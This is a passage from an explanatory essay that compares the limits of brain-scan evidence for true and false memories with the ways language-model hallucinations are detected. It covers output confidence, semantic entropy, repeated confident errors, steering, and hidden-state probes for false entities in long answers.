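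American courts have dealt less with such evidence. In 2001, Terry Harrington, who was trying to overturn a murder conviction in Iowa, offered the results of a P300 test by Lawrence Farwell, who sells the method as "brain fingerprinting". The test supposedly showed that Harrington recognized details of his alibi but not important details of the murder, which had happened more than two decades earlier. A district judge ruled the evidence admissible. The higher court that freed Harrington did not rely on it, because a key eyewitness had by then withdrawn his testimony.

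Other researchers have criticized Farwell for not describing the scoring method fully enough to be replicated. The test also depends on how well people remember details. After as many years as had passed in Harrington's case, a person might well fail to recognize them whether or not that person was at the scene.

Courts have been stricter with fMRI lie detection. According to the National Academies guide, American judges considered and rejected it in at least three cases between 2010 and 2012. A lie detector can't catch a sincere false memory, because the witness isn't lying, but two objections from one of these cases, *United States v. Semrau*, would also apply to a scan offered as proof that a memory is true. A company had scanned a health professional accused of defrauding Medicare and reported that he was truthful overall, but it did not claim to know whether he had told the truth on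 any particular question. The magistrate judge thought this greatly reduced the value of the evidence. The judge also noted that nobody knew the method's error rate in realistic situations.

### Is the limit in the scanner or in the brain?

In *Evidence of memory from brain data*, the legal scholar Emily Murphy and Rissman distinguish technological limits, which better instruments may remove, from biological limits, which come from the nature of memory. They suggest that the failure to separate true memories from false ones may be biological, mainly because the instruments already work well on a closely related task. A classifier can detect from a single trial whether a person feels that they recognize a face, even if it has never processed that person's scans. If the same method can't detect whether the recognition is correct, perhaps true and false recognition are alike in the brain. This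 would fit the common view that people remember an event by retrieving fragments of it and filling the gaps with plausible details.

A brain scan cannot check a memory against a detail the brain never recorded. If a witness never noticed a car's color, the witness's brain holds no record that could contradict a later belief that the car was red. An examiner might try to treat the missing record as a warning sign, but proving that a brain contains no trace of something is very difficult.

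The case for a wider limit is weaker because it depends heavily on the face experiment. People were right about only 56% of the faces they accepted while unsure, so many of those answers were probably guesses. Correct and incorrect guesses should look the same in the brain even if true and false memories look different, so a low AUROC for these answers is weak evidence that true and false memories are indistinguishable. The researchers also smoothed the images before the main analysis, which improved the results overall but blurs fine patterns that might distinguish one memory from another. A better test would compare many confident false memories from each person, which word lists can supply, with true memories held just as confidently.

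More precise instruments might not help, however. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025) reports recordings from individual neurons in the human hippocampus and amygdala. Participants learned two stories about the same person or place, and nearly every neuron that responded to a person or place responded the same way in both stories. The researchers could tell from the neurons' combined activity whom or what a story was about, but not which story it was. Many false memories combine real elements wrongly, like the candy box that was blue in a photograph and red in a sentence. If neurons in these regions represent the elements but not the combination, recording from them more precisely would not reveal the mistake.

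But electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of the neurons in these regions, and information about a whole event may be spread across many more. *Decoding Individual Episodic Memory Traces in the Human Hippocampus* (Chadwick, Hassabis and colleagues, 2010) found that fMRI patterns in the hippocampus could be used to tell which of several rich memories a person was recalling. That is hard to explain if the hippocampus represents only separate people and places, so the single-neuron result can't settle whether it also represents whole events. Even so, identifying which event someone is recalling doesn't show whether it happened the way they remember it.

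## Why does a language model's output confidence miss some hallucinations?

Output confidence misses a hallucination when the model gives the false answer at least as much probability as its correct answers and repeats it at least as reliably. This can happen because the probabilities come from patterns in the training text, which sometimes strongly favor a false answer. Many false answers do get lower confidence, because a model that learned little about a subject tends to spread its probability over many possible answers.

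### Three measures of confidence

The simplest measure of output confidence is the probability of the answer's first token, ignoring introductory words such as "The answer is". The rest of the answer is often easy to predict from that token. After "Pacific", for example, "Ocean" is very likely to come next, whether or not the Pacific is the right ocean.

A second measure is the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens. If a model gives the top token a probability of 0.50 and the next one 0.45, the gap is 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely. If the next one gets only 0.10, the gap is 0.40, even though the top token's probability is the same.

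Both measures depend on wording as well as meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that a model can be torn between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" without being in any doubt about the capital. Their measure, semantic entropy, avoids this problem. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A smaller model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. If $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

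$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose a model gives these answers when someone asks for the capital of France:

| Answer | Probability | Probability of its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.4 | (same group) |
| "London" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Treating the three answers as different gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two that mean Paris gives a semantic entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is. Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing, so a low value indicates high confidence.

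Measures of a model's confidence can disagree. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a small model that answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at almost no token-level uncertainty, yet five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, close to the greatest possible disagreement. A token with a probability above 0.999 should come up nearly every time, so the samples presumably came from a different setup, such as one with more randomness. Whether a model counts as confident can therefore depend on how researchers draw the samples.

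### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Asking a model the same question several times works well for detecting hallucinations when the model is guessing, because its answers tend to differ. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that confidence signals typically distinguish correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 across a range of models and methods. They warn against judging these signals by calibration. In a calibrated model, for example, answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. A model that gave every answer 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for finding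 the errors.

Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

One reason for this cost is that some errors hardly vary at all. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each model's likeliest answer to a question and drew 15 more with some randomness. If all 16 meant the same thing and were wrong, they called the error self-consistent. They then measured how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs:

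| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors, because the researchers had selected errors for which it should be close to zero. It can even do worse than chance, since correct answers sometimes vary a little and so have higher entropy than the errors. Token probabilities also did poorly, which is more informative because the definition of these errors didn't guarantee it.

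On a set of science questions, Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Sampling may therefore become less useful as models improve, because repeated errors, which it can't catch, make up a growing share of the total.

Popular misconceptions are one source of confident errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Incorrect answers had a higher average semantic entropy than correct ones (0.115 against 0.060), but the two groups overlapped heavily. Similarly, people in Koriat's experiments tended to be surer of a wrong answer when it was the popular one.

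### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model that confidently repeats a misconception may never have learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked instead for cases where a model confidently gives a wrong answer even though it can answer the question correctly.

They began with short factual questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they showed the model three worked examples, then took its most likely answer and five more sampled with moderate randomness (a "temperature" of 0.5). They counted the model as knowing the answer only if all six attempts exactly matched the answer in the collection. This test is less strict than it sounds, because sampling at that temperature favors the most likely token more than the model's own probabilities do. If a model gives the right token a probability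 of 0.7 and a single rival 0.3, sampling will pick the right one about 84% of the time, and all five times in 43% of cases.

The researchers then put a short introduction before the question. In one version, the user explains that they are working on a big school project and would like help with the tricky parts. The other version describes two students, Alice and Bob, preparing for a hard test that Bob only needs to pass, and has a few spelling mistakes. Some models then gave different answers:

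| Model | Question | Original answer | New answer | First-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | Who was the publisher of the third *Harry Potter* book? | Scholastic Inc | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |
| Llama-Instruct | What gas does concentrated hydrochloric acid give off? | Hydrogen chloride | Hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
| Gemma-Instruct | Who played the mom on *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |
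| Gemma | What is the measure of the number of different species in an area? | Biodiversity | Species richness | 0.31 |

These examples all come from the school-project version, and each had low semantic entropy. The first error resembles a critical lure because Rowling, who wrote the book but did not publish it, is the name most closely associated with it.

But the last two answers are not clearly wrong. Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake of *Lost in Space*, and "species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area. Simhi and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it didn't match the collection's answer, after filtering out synonyms and near-matches. Some high-certainty "hallucinations" may therefore be correct answers that the collection doesn't list, which would explain why the model was confident.

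The school-project introduction is an ordinary request for help, but the Alice-and-Bob introduction says that Bob is the weaker student, that half marks are enough and that guessing is better than leaving a blank. A model answering as Bob might therefore give a wrong answer because it suits the character. Both versions also came with one worked example instead of three, and this difference, rather than the introduction, may explain why some answers changed.

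### What counts as high certainty?

Confidence is a matter of degree, so the researchers needed a cutoff. They chose the threshold $t$ that misclassified the fewest answers, counting confident errors and unconfident correct answers as equally bad:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \Big[\text{errors with certainty above } t \;+\; \text{correct answers with certainty below } t\Big]$$

Suppose a model gives four wrong answers with certainties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and four correct ones with certainties of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. The threshold that best separates them is between 0.5 and 0.6, and it misclassifies the correct answer at 0.3 and the wrong answer at 0.9. The wrong answer at 0.9 counts as a high-certainty hallucination.

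Now suppose there are ten times as many correct answers, with the same spread. Misclassifying a quarter of them would mean ten times as many mistakes as before, so the best threshold falls to between 0.2 and 0.3, and three of the four errors count as high-certainty. Correct answers greatly outnumbered errors in the experiments, so Simhi and colleagues set the threshold using equal numbers of each to avoid inflating their result.

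Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the confidence threshold, depending on the model, questions and measure of confidence. This percentage is the miss rate of a simple detector that flags answers below the threshold. Some misses are expected because correct and wrong answers overlap in confidence. A detector that catches 60% to 90% of errors could be quite useful if it doesn't flag too many correct answers.

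"High certainty" is also relative to each model, and it includes the species answer in the table, whose first token had a probability of only 0.31. A user seeing that figure would hardly call the answer certain, although the sampled answers all agreed. The Rowling answer is stronger evidence that confidence can fail, because no sensible threshold would flag an answer with a probability of 0.99.

Confident wrong answers were more common in instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests and hold conversations. In the base version of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so a confidence cutoff chosen on a base model could miss many of the errors they see.

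### Do the same errors recur?

If high-certainty errors were random accidents, changing the introduction should produce them on different questions. Simhi and colleagues therefore compared the questions that caused such errors under the two introductions. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. For comparison, they drew 10,000 random sets of the same size from all the model's errors. These are the results for Mistral on TriviaQA, with confidence measured by first-token probability:

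| Version | Most certain errors | Least certain errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28% | 23% | 5% |
| Instruction-tuned | 36% | 14% | 8% |

The errors that the models made with the most certainty recurred far more often than chance would predict, so they aren't just noise. This held for every model, both sets of questions and all three measures of confidence.

But the least certain errors also recurred more often than expected by chance, and in the base model almost as often as the most certain ones. Some of the overlap therefore seems to arise because a model's confidence about a question, high or low, tends to stay similar when the introduction changes. There is better evidence from the instruction-tuned model that high-certainty errors are especially persistent. Some of that persistence might still come from correct answers that the collections don't list, because a model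 would presumably repeat those confidently too.

The researchers also noticed that the first tokens of high-certainty errors were shorter on average, but they have no explanation. A short token's probability might be a poor guide to any one answer because the token can begin many different answers, but the pattern also appeared with semantic entropy.

### Sorting hallucinations by knowledge and certainty

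The next paper from the same group, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorts hallucinations by whether the model knows the answer and whether it is confident in the wrong one:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model doesn't know it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The Rowling answer is an example of certainty misalignment. DeepSeek's three wrong birthdays look like informed hedging, though that name is misleading because none of the answers expressed doubt. A misconception learned in training would be an "uninformed guess". *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?* (2025) divides hallucinations differently, separating "overconfident" from "unaware" ones by how often the model repeats its answer.

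Mistral showed partial knowledge on very few questions. It got all six attempts right on 65% of TriviaQA questions and none right on 32%, leaving fewer than 4% in between. On the harder Natural Questions, the figures were 31% and 64%. The researchers dropped the questions that Mistral got right on only some attempts.

They also tried more natural introductions, including ordinary requests for help and standard instructions to be clear and factual, which human raters judged to be neutral. Depending on the model, these led to errors on 4% to 5% of the TriviaQA questions that the model knew, and 7% to 11% of the Natural Questions. Telling the models to be truthful didn't prevent these errors. When told to give truthful and "meticulously accurate" answers, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

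With the natural introductions, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were high-certainty. Combining the two rates suggests that the base version of Mistral gave high-certainty wrong answers to roughly 1% of the questions it knew in TriviaQA and 4% of those it knew in Natural Questions.

*HACK* also allows a fairer comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, because each model has its own threshold. These are the shares of Mistral's errors that were high-certainty:

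| Measure | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 18% | 22% | 40% | 29% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18% | 22% | 42% | 27% |
| Semantic entropy | 11% | 23% | 20% | 31% |

Instruction tuning made confidence less useful by every measure on TriviaQA, but the two token-based measures improved on Natural Questions. Tuning raises the probabilities that the model gives to its errors, but whether it also makes them harder to separate from correct answers depends on the questions and the measure.

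### Checking what the model knows

A model may still contain a fact after answering incorrectly six times, although six correct answers are good evidence that it can produce the fact. *HACK* tests this division between missing and known facts with steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should correct an error only if the right answer is already in the model.

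The researchers recorded the activity at the last token of correct answers and of hallucinations, and averaged each group. They then pushed the model's activity $E$ away from the average for hallucinations, $H$, and toward the average for correct answers, $F$:

$$E' = E + \alpha\,(F - H)$$

The number $\alpha$ controls the strength of the push. The method applies the push to the 48 attention heads whose activity best separated the two groups. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. The method calculates the direction of the push separately for known and unknown questions.

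Steering corrected up to about 22% of the errors when the model had stored the correct answer, but fewer than 8% when it hadn't. The gap was widest for Gemma with the natural introductions (21% versus 5%) and narrowest for Llama with the Alice-and-Bob introduction (13% versus 7%).

This supports the division, but steering failed on more than three-quarters of the errors that the model could have avoided. Failing to steer the model to an answer is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know the answer. The right answers to known questions were also easy to restore in one sense, because the model had given them six times in a row before the introduction changed. Pushing the activity in random directions, as a comparison, would show how many answers return after any disturbance.

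The few successes on "unknown" questions suggest that the models knew some of those answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites research in which models scored a correct answer above the incorrect ones but never produced it, even in extensive sampling. The six-attempt test would wrongly classify such a fact as unknown.

### Larger models and other tasks

Most of this evidence comes from small open models answering trivia questions. Simhi and colleagues used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. The largest model's confidence in its errors was similar to or slightly higher than that of the 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. They also chose introductions meant to cause errors, and *HACK* acknowledges that errors in normal use may have different causes. We therefore can't use the percentages to estimate how often people encounter confident hallucinations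 from a leading chatbot.

There is better evidence that much larger models also fail to use facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the Wikipedia text that came before it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without reasoning first. For instance, a model might know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

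Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed at least one of two tests, but it counted as known only if the model correctly answered all four versions of a question, two of which were reversed. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. The framework doesn't measure certainty, so the failures could be hesitant guesses or confident errors.

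*Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports that three larger models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave their wrong answers an average stated confidence above 0.91. Stated confidence is separate from output confidence and can differ from the probabilities behind an answer, so this result doesn't show that semantic entropy or token probabilities would have missed those errors.

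*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests rather than trivia, and many of the requests were impossible. Of the hallucinations, 66% were confident fabrications, judged by how the models behaved. In 21% of all cases, the code ran and the only error was a false claim about what it did. Running the program would not expose such an error, and the model's manner would give the programmer no reason to look for one. Models that hallucinated less seemed more likely to admit a problem when they did hallucinate, but this trend was not statistically significant.

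These findings complicate a claim by Yona and colleagues that developers can fix a model's truly confident errors only by teaching it more facts. The claim makes sense for a misconception or a missing fact, but Mistral had already named the right publisher six times before it answered "J.K. Rowling", so teaching it the publisher again might not help. If the model still stores the correct answer, its hidden states might carry some sign of the error that the output probabilities don't.

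## How does a probe detect hallucinations, and how well?

Most probes multiply each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, add the results, and convert the total into a probability that the text is false. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on text they have already labeled true or false. In long answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, probes like this separate false details from true ones much better than the model's output confidence does. They still miss roughly 30% of the false details at a threshold that wrongly flags one in ten true details.

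### Judging single statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that a model needs some representation of truth to predict text well. For example, a writer is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by saying that this is an old misconception, but is more likely to move on to other planets after "The Earth orbits the sun".

They also explained how a model could represent truth and still write something false. It produces one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural way to start a sentence, because Pluto was once the smallest planet, but few endings make it true. GPT-4 completed it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, when it is one of the two largest. The hidden states at the end of such a sentence might therefore show an error that was absent at the start.

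To test this, Azaria and Mitchell built a set of 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of them from tables. For example, they paired "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" with a false version that used 34, a number from another row. They ran each statement through a language model and trained a small neural network on the model's hidden states. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning which facts about a topic were true.

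With OPT-6.7B, an early open model, the best of five layers gave an average accuracy of 71%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 61% for statements about animals to 81% for cities. The same kind of network reached 54% when it used vectors from BERT, a different language model. OPT itself also reached 54% when the researchers showed it a few labeled examples and asked it to judge the statements. The hidden-state method's average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, depending on the model. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested the method on altered versions of true and false statements and concluded that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance.

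### Labeling names and dates in long answers

A long chatbot answer can mix true and false claims, so a single verdict on the whole answer is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. They focused on entities such as names, dates, places, quantities and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end and can be looked up.

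The researchers first needed answers with many errors. They started with LongFact, a collection of 2,280 factual prompts, and added about ten times as many of their own. The new prompts covered specialized topics, biographies, research questions that called for references, and landmark American court cases. Each prompt ended by asking for as many specific details as possible, which gave the models many chances to invent something.

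Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and marked each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be correct in its context, so a real person credited with someone else's discovery would not count as supported. The researchers treated both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinations, so a true detail too obscure for the search to confirm counted as one. Claude occasionally annotated text that wasn't in the answer, so the researchers discarded any annotation that did not match the answer word for word.

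### Training the probe

The basic version is a linear probe. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state for token $i$, the probe gives that token the score

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A weighted sum of 0 becomes 0.50, a sum of 2 becomes 0.88 and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. The researchers took the hidden states from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. In Llama 3.1 8B this is layer 30 of 32, and the probe has only 4,097 learned numbers. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

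An entity usually spans several tokens, and often only one of them is wrong. Suppose a model writes that someone was "born in 2002" when the year was 2001, and a probe gives these scores:

| Token | born | in | 20 | 02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A good probe should do this, because nothing is wrong until the last token. But the label applies to the whole phrase, so the standard training penalty for a false token, $-\ln p$, adds up to 6.3 over the four tokens and pushes the probe to raise its score for "born". Obeso and colleagues therefore added a second penalty that depends only on the highest score in each entity. The highest score here is 0.9, so that penalty is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.1. If the date had been correct, the same score would have given a penalty of $-\ln(1-0.9)$, or 2.3.

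The full loss combines the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_i a_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_s \text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE is the penalty just described, which equals $-\ln p$ for something labeled false and $-\ln(1-p)$ for anything else. The first sum covers every token $i$ and the second covers every entity $s$. The label $y$ is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The weight $a_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, because ordinary words greatly outnumber entities and would otherwise dominate the first sum. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe begins with feedback on every token and gradually learns to concentrate on the most informative one. In testing, the researchers again scored each entity by its highest-scoring token.

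An optional addition is low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights inserted into the layers before the probe. They reshape the hidden states to make errors easier to detect. Since the model also uses those states to write, its answers change too, unless training penalizes such changes. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | AUROC on long answers | Accuracy on a general knowledge exam | Comparisons won against the original model |
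|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 71% | 50% (same model) |
| Adapters, default training | 0.89 | 67% | 34% |
| Adapters, strong penalty for changing the output | 0.89 | 71% | 53% |

The strong penalty preserved the model's abilities and barely worsened detection. The adapters still change the model's hidden states, so the results of the linear probe, which leaves those states unchanged, are a better guide to what the original states contain.

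### Results on long answers

The table gives each method's AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B and, in parentheses, the share of errors it caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of correct items:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
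| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.79 (40%) | 0.86 (69%) | 0.88 (65%) |

Two simpler measures based on token probabilities did no better than semantic entropy on LongFact. The probes did as well on medical questions from HealthBench as on LongFact, which is encouraging because no HealthBench answers were used in training. They also did about equally well on names, dates, organizations and other types of entity.

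The comparison on long answers is probably unfair to semantic entropy. To compute it, the researchers cut the answer off just before an entity and had the model continue ten times. After "She won several awards, including", the ten continuations might name ten different awards that she really won. Semantic entropy would then be high even though the model was certain about each award. This problem mostly disappears with trivia questions, which usually have one right answer, and the probe's lead was smaller there. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, uncertainty about the next token beat the linear probe on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.92.

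Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether sentences in their answers contained a hallucination. This worked fairly well for trivia (0.81 to 0.89) but poorly for long answers (0.58 to 0.68), and training the models to answer the question helped only slightly.

Training a model can work better than probing it on a related task. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to teach models to predict, before trying a problem, whether they could solve it. On mathematics, two small models scored 0.84 and 0.85 on a measure that averages performance over solvable and unsolvable problems, while probes scored 0.70 and 0.71. The training changed the models' weights, which a probe does not do. Because the models made their predictions before attempting an answer, the result doesn't show that this training would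 catch a false date in a finished paragraph.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model's answers contain 1,000 entities, of which 100 are false. A probe that catches 70% of false entities and wrongly flags 10% of true ones will produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| True | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 160 flags, or 44%, are correct. Checking 160 entities at random would find about 16 errors, so checking the flagged ones finds more than four times as many. Among the entities the probe doesn't flag, 3.6% are false, compared with 10% of all entities.

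Deleting or blocking whatever the probe flags loses correct answers that checking could keep. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, by replacing an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With it, the model attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. For every 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, but right answers also fell from about 21 to 10. The researchers consider this loss too large for practical use.

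### How good are the labels?

All these figures measure agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors. A person independently checked 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

In a controlled test of the labeling system, the researchers rewrote Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. The system caught 729 (81%). It missed the other 175 because it didn't pick them out for checking, and it never marked an inserted error as supported. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

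That false-positive rate could make many of the hallucination labels wrong. If 100 of 1,000 entities were false, the labeler would correctly mark about 81 as hallucinations, but it would also mark about 142 true ones. Only about 36% of the entities it marked would be false. If 400 were false, that share would rise to about 77%. The prompts were meant to produce many errors, so the labels are probably more reliable than in the first example. But the researchers acknowledge that real hallucinations may be harder to check than altered passages from Wikipedia.

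Random mistakes in the labels would make a probe look worse than it is, but systematic mistakes could make it look better. For example, if Claude often failed to confirm obscure facts and the probe learned to flag obscurity, the two would agree even when both were wrong. Relabeling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 changed the AUROC by only about 0.01, so the results don't depend much on which of the two models did the labeling. However, two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

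Labeling by entity also misses some errors and fits others awkwardly. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year are both real, and only the connection between them might be false. The labeling system sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the method does not specifically target false relationships, faulty reasoning or conflicts with a supplied document.

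### Transfer to other models and tasks

A probe on one model can detect hallucinations in another model's answers. Obeso and colleagues trained probes with adapters on five models and tested each probe on the other models' answers. The AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe was tested on its own model's answers. Probes on larger models did better overall, and hallucinations were easier to detect in answers from smaller models. A probe for Mistral Small did about equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or on Llama 3.1 8B's.

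Users of closed models could therefore pass the answers through an open model and probe its hidden states. But the second model has no access to the first model's internal states, so the probe can't detect any uncertainty represented there during writing. It relies only on the text and the second model's own knowledge, which makes it more like a fact-checker than a lie detector. The equivalent in memory research would be scanning a listener's brain instead of the witness's.

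The mathematics result hints at an even broader signal. The linear probe reached 0.86 even though its training data contained no mathematics problems. A worked solution has no entities to label, so the researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. Solution length may explain part of the result, because harder problems tend to need longer solutions, and a longer text gives the probe more chances to produce one high score.

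Probes transferred less well from short answers to long ones than from long to short. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the best AUROC on trivia, but probes trained only on trivia fell about 0.10 short of the best on long answers, no matter how many trivia examples they had. This is inconvenient because trivia answers are much cheaper to label.

### Newer probes

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, improved the linear probe without changing the model's weights. They inserted a few learned vectors into the model's input, as though they were extra words, and trained these together with the probe. The extra vectors alter the hidden states in a way that makes wrong answers easier to recognize. The method judges an answer as a whole, and it beat a linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. For the largest model, Qwen3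 32B, the AUROCs were:

| Questions | Linear probe | With learned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Medical exam (MedQA) | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The linear probe's 0.76 on trivia is far below the 0.95 that Obeso and colleagues reported on the same collection, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, which removed many of the difficult cases. The models and the methods of marking answers also differed.

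The improvement largely disappeared on unfamiliar material. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two question sets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B, the new method scored 0.63 on trivia, 0.53 on medicine and 0.52 on mathematics. The linear probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57. These results are hard to reconcile with the entity probes' good mathematics score. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers on many subjects, and that variety may have helped, but their probes also read every token of a solution instead of a single position.

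*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports much worse results for probes that classify individual tokens. Linear probes had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.57, while a method that used no hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.83. Adding hidden states to that method made it slightly worse. The probes still scored lower than that method after a search of all 32 layers of a Llama 2 model for a better signal.

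Differences in scoring may explain some of this disagreement. The median entity in Obeso and colleagues' data is five tokens long, and a probe that flags only the decisive token gets full credit for catching the entity. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the flags with the labels token by token, so the same probe would get credit for only one of the five false tokens.

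Scoring whole entities in these tests relied on the labeling system to mark where each entity began and ended, but a probe running on a live conversation doesn't have those marks. To address this, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained two probes on Gemma 3 12B, one to locate factual claims and one to judge whether each was false. They found that splitting the task was critical for catching errors reliably.

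Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire also used probes to reduce hallucinations. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model decided whether to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes graded its retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning trained it to produce better ones. The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer errors by itself, 13 from resolving the flagged errors, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made later errors less likely. Switching off the probes after training would therefore remove most of the benefit.

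### Training on high-certainty errors

Few of these studies separate high-certainty errors from low-certainty ones. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained probes specifically on high-certainty hallucinations about facts stored in the model.

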